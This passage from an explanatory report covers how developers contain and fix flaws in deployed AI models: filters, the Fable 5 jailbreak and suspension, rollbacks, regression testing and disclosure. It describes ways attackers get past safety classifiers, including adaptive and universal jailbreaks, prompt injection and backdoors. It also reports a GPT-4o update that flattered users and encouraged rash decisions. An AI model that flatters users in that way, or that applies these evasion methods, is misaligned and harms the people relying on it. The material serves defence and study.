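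They say a developer relying on this method must notice new attacks quickly. The experiment assumed that a later review of the model's answers would reveal which attacks had succeeded. The developer also needs procedures for updating, testing and releasing the filter quickly, and the filter must generalise to changed attacks.

The most important condition is that a single successful attack must not be catastrophic. The method learns from attacks that have worked, so it cannot prevent the first one. That may be acceptable when a jailbreak produces an insulting poem, or when an attacker needs weeks of conversation with the model to do serious harm, but not when a single answer could give someone the missing step for a biological weapon.

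### Attackers who adapt

Developers can train classifiers before anyone finds an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then used language models to generate training examples from it for an input and an output classifier. In automated tests, the classifiers lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

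Human attackers did better when Anthropic put a demonstration version online in February 2025 and invited the public to break it. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. Even one successful method can let many others bypass the filters if its author publishes it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, some of which were filters. Most had a reported attack success rate near zero, but the original tests had mainly used attacks designed before the defence existed. When the researchers designed new attacks for each defence, these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A developer who tests a new filter only on the attack that prompted it will probably overestimate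 how well it protects the model.

The filter is also a model with flaws, so a developer who relies on one classifier has two models to defend. Peng and colleagues found that their original classifier completely stopped one of the six attacks, so they added text to that attack that made the classifier label the message safe. The main model's refusal training and a later review of its records can each catch attacks that the classifier misses, provided they do not fail on the same inputs.

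### The Fable 5 outage

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 along with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic let only a small group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, for defensive work. The public could use Fable 5, which had classifiers that blocked most requests related to cybersecurity.

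Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials and the Treasury secretary on 11 June.

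On the afternoon of 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not do so. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

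The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) reports that he lost access at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the government's order arrived. The error message directed him to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers it lets through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about excessive blocking before the suspension.

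The 99% figure comes from Anthropic's own tests and applies to one technique. The company did not publish a rate for altered versions. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the share of attacks that got past the best filter was about 16 times as large for altered attacks as for the originals, so the new classifier may also do noticeably worse when attackers change the technique.

Fable 5 was offline for about two and a half weeks, but Anthropic could not legally have restored access until the government lifted its order, even if the filtering classifier had been ready on the second day. Herrera and Nolan report that talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of organisations use Mythos 5 again, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

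The government wanted more than a filter. It lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose them, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

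Engineering still mattered, because the administration had demanded a fix from the start. Anthropic did not say when the classifier was ready. It must have built the classifier in at most three weeks, and possibly much less, because Amazon's researchers were testing the newly released model.

### How serious was the bypass?

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks argued a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which the White House asked to review the problem, believed users could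 strip away Fable 5's safeguards. Reuters (2026) reported that the commerce secretary cited in the order the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only capabilities that other models already had. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code.

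Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic sent it to her. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers' requests, to repair flawed code and test the repairs, were ordinary defensive work. Some of the flaws were already public, and others had been planted for the study. Turning the model's output into test scripts took several manual steps. She thinks removing the behaviour would make the model worse at defence. CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the order, and quotes a statement by Senator Mark Warner questioning whether security was the real motive.

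The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the demonstrated output was not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence on whether a skilled attacker could have extended the method, which seems to be what worried the NSA. The public evidence cannot settle that question, because the press received the NSA's conclusion without the tests behind it, Anthropic made the comparison itself, and Moussouris knew of no other outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's account of their opinion.

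Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) said that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough, while a source close to the company disputed parts of that account. Each side could defend its position because there was no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic and its partners have since begun to draft one.

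### Narrowing a broad filter

The quickest filter to build is often one that blocks a whole subject. Anthropic did this with biology when it launched Fable 5, because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Almost every biology question, including those about symptoms and laboratory results, went to a less capable model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the filter. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for permitted and forbidden content, asked internal and outside experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that the new version still blocked harmful material and research with both peaceful and harmful uses. In Anthropic's tests, the 7 August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to the other model by about 85%. The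 filter still blocked professional work in fields such as virology.

The broad filter let people use Fable 5 for other subjects from the first day. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. But until a better filter was ready, doctors and students had to use a weaker model for harmless questions.

A classifier can raise fewer false alarms because the rules it enforces are looser, as well as because it has become more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the newer model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. The new policy permits some of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. It also partly addresses Moussouris's complaint that "trigger-happy guardrails" get in the way of defenders.

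### Rolling back to an earlier version

In a rollback, the developer sends users' requests to an earlier version of the model. That version needs no new training and has already passed its tests, so the delay depends mostly on how quickly the developer can switch its servers.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to a combination of training changes, one of which rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Although nobody had attacked the model, the case is a useful guide to the timing of a rollback, because a developer would use the same procedure to withdraw a version with a security flaw.

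| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April, late evening | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins the rollback |
| 29 April | The earlier version is back in use, after about 24 hours of work |

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and this change reached users before the rollback began. The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while moving so many users. In all, the faulty version was fully in use for about four days.

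Circumstances favoured a rollback. Users could see the fault and complained about it publicly within days. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version. The update had introduced the fault, and the earlier version's flattery was mild enough that going back to it solved most of the problem.

A rollback fails when the older version has the same flaw. If Anthropic's tests are right, replacing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 or even Haiku 4.5 would not have stopped users from getting the output in Amazon's report. The same problem affects the new classifier, which sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Attackers lose access to Fable 5's greater skill, but they may still be able to get that output.

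A planted backdoor can also survive a rollback. If poisoned documents have been in the training data for two years, every version trained in that time may contain the backdoor. Prompt injection exploits a weakness that all current language models share to some degree, and older versions are often easier to attack. For example, a developer who rolled back from GPT-5.6 to GPT-5.1 to escape a different flaw would again be exposed to attacks that the newer model resists.

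Before rolling back, developers can run the known attack on each stored version and compare success rates. They should also run older attacks that later versions were trained to resist. These tests are less useful for a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. In that case, the developer needs a version from before the suspect data entered training, which requires good records of each version's training data.

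### Restricting features and users

Often only some uses of a model are dangerous. The developer can stop a vulnerable email assistant from sending messages, or require the user to approve each one, and still let it summarise the inbox. Restricting a model this way works well when the danger comes from a tool it uses, but is harder when the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for a weapon.

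The developer can also limit who uses the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Such limits require the developer to know who the users are, so an order that covered only foreign nationals led to a complete shutdown.

Rate limits cap the number of requests each user can make. They matter because an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get past an imperfect filter. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

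**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a filter lets 1% of attempts through, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of five attempts a day lowers the chance to about 5% a day, but the attacker can return the next day or open more accounts.

Closing accounts after repeated alarms is more effective. Suppose the same filter flags the other 99% of attempts, and the developer closes an account after three flags. The attacker then has about a 3% chance of getting one of the first three attempts through, and would need about 34 accounts on average for one success. The developer can make this harder by requiring a payment card or proof of identity for each account.

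Legitimate users can lose their accounts too. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a person who makes 1,000 requests has about an 8% chance of getting at least three false flags. In practice, false flags tend to cluster, so a security researcher or a toxicologist would face a much higher risk. A human reviewer should therefore check the account before closing it, or the flags should expire after a few days.

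Developers need records to review accounts. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 users for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted in its June statement that the policy hurts it with customers. A developer that immediately deletes conversations protects privacy better but may be unable to connect a series of attempts by the same attacker.

### Shutting the service down

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and users soon got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability it had overlooked, although it had prepared for many other kinds of abuse.

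Shutting Tay down was easy because it ran on Microsoft's servers and nobody depended on it for anything important. A filter would have been a poor substitute because abusive messages can take countless forms, and Tay could keep learning new ones. A week later Microsoft accidentally switched the chatbot back on during testing, then took it down again when it began to misbehave. The shutdown was meant as a stopgap, but Microsoft never returned Tay to general use.

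By 2026 the consequences of a shutdown were much larger. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and businesses had begun to build it into their own products. Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed online, so those customers had something to switch to. Switching is much easier for a customer that has already tested its software with a second model.

Losing a service can also be dangerous. Security staff who were using Fable 5 to find and repair flaws in their software had to stop or use something weaker, while attackers could turn to other models. Hospital staff may have to do a model's work by hand, and a moving car has to stop safely before its driving model can be switched off.

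A developer cannot shut down weights that people have already downloaded. It can withdraw the file and warn users, but existing copies will keep working. Most stopgaps for those copies, and for models inside devices that rarely connect to the internet, depend on the people who operate them.

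## Testing the fixed model and getting it to every user

Stopgaps protect users while the developer finishes the fixed model, but attackers can keep using the flaw until that model has passed its tests and replaced the old one. A repair can damage unrelated abilities, so the tests have to cover everything users rely on.

### Better on average, worse in particular cases

Researchers often call a regression a "negative flip", because the answer flips from right to wrong. Average accuracy hides regressions, since new successes cancel them out:

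**Change in accuracy = share of cases newly right − share of cases newly wrong**

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how many mistakes an updated image classifier corrects and how many new ones it makes. When they replaced a small classifier, ResNet-18, with a larger one, ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%. For every 10,000 test images, the new model corrected about 928 of the old model's mistakes but made 489 new ones, so an update that lowers the overall error rate can still make the model worse for some users.

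Retraining causes regressions even when the design and the data stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of another classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images, so replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the images.

Their remedy, focal distillation, makes the usual penalty for drifting from the old model's outputs heavier for training images that the old model had classified correctly. In the main experiments, it was six times as heavy for those images. When they retrained ResNet-18, this cut regressions from 6.44% of test images to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. In the update to ResNet-50, it cut regressions from 4.89% to 2.92%. However, a much heavier penalty on the correctly classified images produced more regressions than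 no penalty at all.

When fixing a security flaw, the developer would probably have to exclude the inputs that trigger it from the penalty. Otherwise the penalty would work against the counter-data.

### Regressions in language models

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single wrong answer after an update proves little. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they checked the procedure by shuffling the answers between versions 1,000 times, it found no changes in at least 95% of the shuffles.

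| Update | Test | Change in average accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
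| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After every update, the model did reliably worse on some questions, even when its average score rose. The share of such questions would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models neither always passed nor always failed. The updates were also general upgrades, and a small repair might change less of the model's behavior.

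Xu and Wu emphasise that a single run per question detects none of the 457 reliable changes they found across all their comparisons. It could not detect any, because one answer from each version is never enough to show a statistically significant difference. Their count of raw changes between right and wrong answers is more useful to a developer. A single run showed a change from right to wrong for 87 of the 202 reliable regressions. It also showed 88 such changes on questions that had not reliably got worse. A developer who asks each question once would therefore miss more than half of the regressions, and half of the apparent ones would be doubtful.

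Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's loss on following instructions came from formatting. Its score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored superficial differences in format. Even a stray heading that a person might overlook may break a program that expects a fixed format. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Claude models, found similar faults, such as explanations added to answers that should have contained only code. In one case, a database function passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change by the provider was responsible, but random variation between runs could explain the result equally well.

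Users also depend on model behavior they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that 22.9% of cases got worse. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt didn't state. From one GPT-4o version to the next, for example, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A company that never wrote down such a requirement probably has no test for it.

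An update can also make a model less resistant to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls a loss of resistance on a particular input a "robustness negative flip". In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 hostile prompts to two generations of models. The prompts succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, and more often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 than against Sonnet 3.5, but less often against the newer of two Pixtral models. Only the direction of these changes is usable, because the paper gives inconsistent figures for their size and the panel of people rating the answers changed between rounds. The results are still a good reason to rerun every known attack on a fixed model, including attacks that earlier versions resisted.

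*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen regression suite (a fixed set of important tasks and past failures) and running it whenever the model or its prompts change. The suite checks whether answers meet set requirements, so harmless changes in wording do not count as failures. Developers also need new tests, because a team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same suite will gradually fit the model to those tests.

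Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict regressions while the model is running, so that software could send risky requests back to the old version. The best warning sign depended on the task and on the pair of models, and the method needs access to the models' internal calculations. It is also risky after a security fix, because an attacker who gets a request sent to the old version can use the old flaw. (Sheng and Lu count regressions as a share of the cases the old model got right. By that measure, the 4.89% in Yan and colleagues' update to ResNet-50 becomes 7.0%, so rates from different papers are not always comparable.)

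### Users who know the old model's mistakes

People who work with a model learn when to distrust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game in which online workers sorted objects with advice from an AI system. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also ignore the advice and have the answer computed, which earned nothing. The system was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects it got wrong.

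Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the system's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If the updated system made errors on objects it used to get right, workers did worse than with no update, though their performance later settled as they learned the new pattern.

The game's payments show how this can happen. Suppose all the errors are on blue squares, which make up 20% of the objects, and a worker has learned to accept the advice on everything else. The worker earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. An update then fixes the blue squares but introduces errors on 15% of objects, all of other kinds. Until the worker notices, the worker's average falls to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents, even though the system is more accurate than before.

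Bansal and colleagues also measured how many of the old model's correct answers stayed correct after an update. The share was only 40% for one model that predicted deaths in hospital, but they had retrained it on 5,000 examples instead of 200, a much larger change than most repairs would involve. A penalty for new errors, similar in purpose to focal distillation, preserved more of the correct answers, at first with little loss of accuracy.

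### The rule of three

A repaired model that passes every test may still fail occasionally. If it fails each test independently with probability p, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
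3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so **p ≈ 3 ÷ n**.

This result is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3 ÷ n, the tests would have had at least a 95% chance of revealing a failure.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
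| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To show that a failure affects at most one request in a million, the developer needs three million tests without a failure. That may be practical if a program can check the answers, but a person spending a minute on each would need 50,000 hours. With a single failure, the developer would need about 4.7 million tests for the same assurance. If the developer changes the weights to remove that failure, the count strictly has to start again, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

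The best-known application is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars. The report uses the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. One hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, which is longer than any developer could wait before releasing a security fix.

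The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the model's real use. Running one prompt 3,000 times bounds the failure rate for that prompt only. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, so a backdoored model could pass three million ordinary tests that lack the trigger and still fail every time an attacker uses it. The bound describes how often users will run into a failure by accident, but it is little help in judging how easily an attacker could cause one.

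### Simulation and targeted tests

Developers can save most of those miles by testing the dangerous situation directly. The calculation splits the failure rate in two:

**Failures per mile = dangerous situations per mile × chance of failure in each one**

Suppose a car meets a stop sign with stickers on it once every 100,000 miles. If the repaired model reads 3,000 such signs correctly in simulation, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails on at most 0.1% of them, or once every 100 million miles. Meeting 3,000 of these signs on real roads would take 300 million miles of driving. Simulated tests can also run in parallel, and they endanger nobody.

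The saving depends on a good estimate of how often the situation occurs and on simulated signs that affect the model as real ones would. If the simulator leaves out low sunlight and the true failure rate is 1% per sign, the car will fail at ten times the rate allowed in the calculation. The tests also don't detect regressions elsewhere, such as a new failure to see cyclists, so developers have to run broader tests too.

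Programs can help find situations that nobody thought to test. Evtimov and colleagues point to tools that generate inputs to activate as many of a network's units as possible, much as software testers try to run every line of a program. Activating a unit does not test everything it can contribute to, so high coverage is weaker evidence of thorough testing for a network than for ordinary code.

### Software built around the old model

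A fixed model can pass all its tests and still break the software that uses it. Suppose a bank's staff review every payment that a fraud model scores above 0.9. If the old model scores 2% of payments above 0.9 and the new one scores 6% above it, staff have three times as many payments to review, even though both models rank payments equally well. An engineer may be able to convert the new scores to the old scale, but only after collecting enough of them.

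Stored outputs can take longer to replace. A photo service may store a list of numbers that its model calculates for each picture, and compare the lists to find similar pictures. Lists from different models usually can't be compared, so the service has to recalculate all of them before it can switch. If it has 100 million pictures and can process two million a day, the old model has to keep running for 50 days after the new one is ready. Delays of this kind let flaws persist in the systems Evtimov and colleagues examined.

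Researchers have found vulnerabilities that came from the code combining the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them. A developer therefore has to test the whole system as well as the repaired model. In business software, a single question may pass through separate model calls that run a safety check, interpret the request, search, write the answer and format it. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends retesting each of these steps when the model changes.

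### Releasing a hosted model in stages

A developer that hosts its own model can replace it for everyone at once, but many release the fixed model to a small share of users first, so that a regression missed in testing harms fewer people. If a regression affects one request in 1,000 on a service with a million requests a day, and staff take two days to notice it, a full release causes 2,000 failures, while a release to 1% of users causes 20.

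The drawback is that everyone else keeps the old flaw for longer. Take the earlier invented service with 500 successful attacks a day, or 5 a day behind a filter that stops 99% of them, and assume that the new model resists the attack completely:

| Users with the new model | Days | Successful attacks without a filter | Successful attacks with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 990 | 10 |
| 10% | 2 | 900 | 9 |
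| 50% | 2 | 500 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 2,390 | 24 |

The developer can release the model slowly if it has a good filter, but without one, a slow release may do more harm than the regressions it is meant to catch. The table also assumes that attackers are spread evenly among users. An attacker may instead open new accounts until one reaches the old model, so the true totals could be higher.

A small first stage catches only fairly common faults. Releasing the new model to 1% of users for two days provides 20,000 requests. Even if none fails, the failure rate under the rule of three could still be as high as about 150 a day once everyone has the model. Some faults also take time to notice. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached everyone two days before the company began to correct it. A longer first stage might have confined the problem to a small group of users.

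### Devices that are often offline

A model inside a device changes only when the device receives the new weights. The developer may have to prepare and test a separate version for each generation of hardware, and the device needs enough storage to keep the old model until the new one works. Owners can also delay the update. Car makers can send many updates over the air, but a regulator may have to approve a change to a medical model first.

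A few devices can account for most of the remaining exposure. Suppose a company has 10,000 devices in use. Of these, 9,000 connect every day, 900 connect once a month, and 100 never connect until a technician visits a year later. After one day, 90% of the devices have the fix. The table counts device-days, the number of devices multiplied by the average number of days each one waits:

| Devices | Average wait | Device-days with the flaw |
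|---|---|---|
| 9,000 that connect daily | Half a day | 4,500 |
| 900 that connect monthly | 15 days | 13,500 |
| 100 that wait for a technician | 365 days | 36,500 |

The last 1% of devices accounts for about two-thirds of the total exposure. A company could truthfully report "90% updated within a day", but readers would learn little from that figure about how long attackers can keep using the flaw. Sending technicians to the 100 offline devices after a month would reduce exposure more than any improvement to the automatic updates.

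### How long old versions stay in use

Even hosted models often outlive their replacements. Business customers can usually choose a particular version so that their software keeps behaving in the same way. Xu and Wu could still use GPT-5.4 in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI had released two successors. *AI Assurance* reports that providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. A customer who waits for the retirement date could therefore keep a flawed version for a year or more after a fixed one is available. (Retirement dates show how long a version is available, and not how many customers still use it.)

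Customers have good reasons to wait before switching, because they have to test their own software with the new model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to move its software to a new model the first time. Tursio then built a set of tests for such moves and rewrote the failing prompts until every test passed, which cut the time to a couple of weeks. This is one company's account of its own method, but it gives an idea of how long customers take to switch after a provider releases a new model. In the meantime, the provider can protect every version it hosts by putting the same filter in front of all of them.

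### Weights that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot replace other people's copies or shut them down. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes such a model as the only kind a user can truly own, and notes that releasing the weights makes gatekeeping impossible. A flawed version may therefore never disappear. Sheng and Lu's 2026 study still included Llama 2, which Meta had released about three years earlier. Researchers have good reasons to keep old models, but the same files remain available to everyone else.

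Whether users install a fix depends partly on whom the flaw harms. A company whose assistant obeys hidden instructions in emails has a strong reason to download the fixed model, while someone who wants a jailbroken model will prefer to keep the old one. The fixed release protects against such a person only if they did not save the earlier weights and cannot find another copy.

Flaws also pass to derived models. Companies often adapt an open-weight model to their own work by training an adapter, a small set of added weights. The original weights stay in place, so any flaw in them remains unless the adapter happens to suppress it. When the developer fixes the original, each company has to get the new version, retrain its adapter and test the result again. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found that updating the original model causes regressions even when the company repeats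 exactly the same adapter training. Their method trains the new adapter to imitate the old model's predictions where it would otherwise get a word wrong. This reduced regressions by up to 40% in updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2.

Each further step adds delay. If the original developer takes 40 days to publish a fix, a company takes 30 to rebuild its adapted model, and its customers take 20 to install it, attackers can exploit the flaw for 90 days. Some companies will never rebuild their models because they have gone out of business, have lost the training data, or do not know which original model a supplier used. Reliable records of each model's origin would at least let a developer warn the companies it can still reach.

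## Disclosure and recorded times to a fix

Companies that use a flawed model can't protect themselves until someone tells them about the flaw, but a warning with too much detail also helps attackers. In ordinary software, researchers and developers usually manage this conflict through coordinated disclosure:

1. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to the developer.
2. The developer confirms the flaw and prepares a fix.
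3. The developer releases the fix with a short public advisory.
4. The finder publishes the technical details, ideally after most users have installed the fix.

The finder usually sets a deadline so that the developer can't put off the fix indefinitely. The best-known deadline is Google's Project Zero's 90 days. If the developer ships a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the developer gets only 7 days. Publication can help even without a fix, because users can then switch off the affected feature.

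The convention works best when one developer is responsible for the flaw and can remove it completely, but model flaws often meet neither condition.

### One attack, several companies

The same jailbreak may work on models from several companies, because the companies train similar models on similar data. Suppose an attack works on five companies' models, and the companies need 10, 25, 40, 80 and 130 days to fix it. If the fastest company publishes the attack on day 10, attackers can use it against the other four for a combined 235 days. If all five wait until day 90 to publish, only the slowest company is still exposed, for 40 days. But users of all five models go without a warning for 90 days, and an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime.

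A shared deadline is also harder to meet. If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of finishing within 90 days, the chance that all five do is about 33% (0.8⁵).

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. It praises the programme that Anthropic set up for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the model was suspended. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. But the programme pays nothing and does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

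*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider system for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard report form, and developers would accept reports on many kinds of flaw and promise not to sue people who test in good faith. A shared centre would pass each report to every company it might affect, so researchers would not have to guess which companies are vulnerable. The centre would also hold working attacks on many models, so a leak could be very damaging.

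Even when only one product is vulnerable, it may be unclear who should fix it. A bank's chatbot may come from a software supplier that rents the underlying model from an AI company. A researcher who tricks the chatbot sees only the bank's website. The bank can restrict what the chatbot can access, the supplier can change its instructions, and only the AI company can change the weights. Each company may spend days determining that another is responsible for the flaw.

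The lack of a complete fix is harder to solve with better procedures. Publishing a software flaw's details does little harm once everyone has installed the patch. But if an attack still works on a retrained model in 1% of attempts, publishing it helps anyone willing to try a few hundred times, however long the finder has waited.

### Identifiers for model flaws

Organisations track software flaws with CVE identifiers, unique labels from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, consider what would happen if machine-learning flaws received them too.

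The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have a CVE identifier, and civilian federal agencies generally treat "known" vulnerabilities as those in the database. Commercial scanners also identify the version of a program and look up the CVE entries for it. A model flaw without an identifier can therefore be missing from the lists that security staff work through, even if researchers have published papers about it.

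The programme has no strict definition of a vulnerability. A flaw must count as one if the product's owner considers it one, and should count if the body that assigns identifiers decides that it breaks the product's security policy. A new flaw with a harmful effect may count if somebody merely reports it. A developer can therefore get an identifier for a jailbreak by calling it a vulnerability, but an outside researcher who disagrees with the developer has a weaker claim.

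Deciding what the identifier should cover is also hard. Spring and colleagues distinguish flaws in a product's configuration, in the product itself, in a protocol that many products follow, and in an underlying algorithm. All products that use a flawed protocol share one identifier, but only if nobody can use the protocol securely. The shared identifier makes clear that the protocol's designers have to fix the flaw. A flaw in an algorithm can also have its own identifier, as does a weakness in MD5, an old method of calculating a short fingerprint of a file.

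Prompt injection affects all current language models, so it looks like a flaw in the underlying method. But a developer can use a language model fairly safely by keeping untrusted text and powerful tools away from it, so the rule for a shared identifier may not apply. No standards body is responsible for language models in general. In practice, an identifier usually covers one affected product. EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. That entry helps people track Microsoft's repair, but the owner of another company's assistant would not learn from it that the same kind of attack may work on their product.

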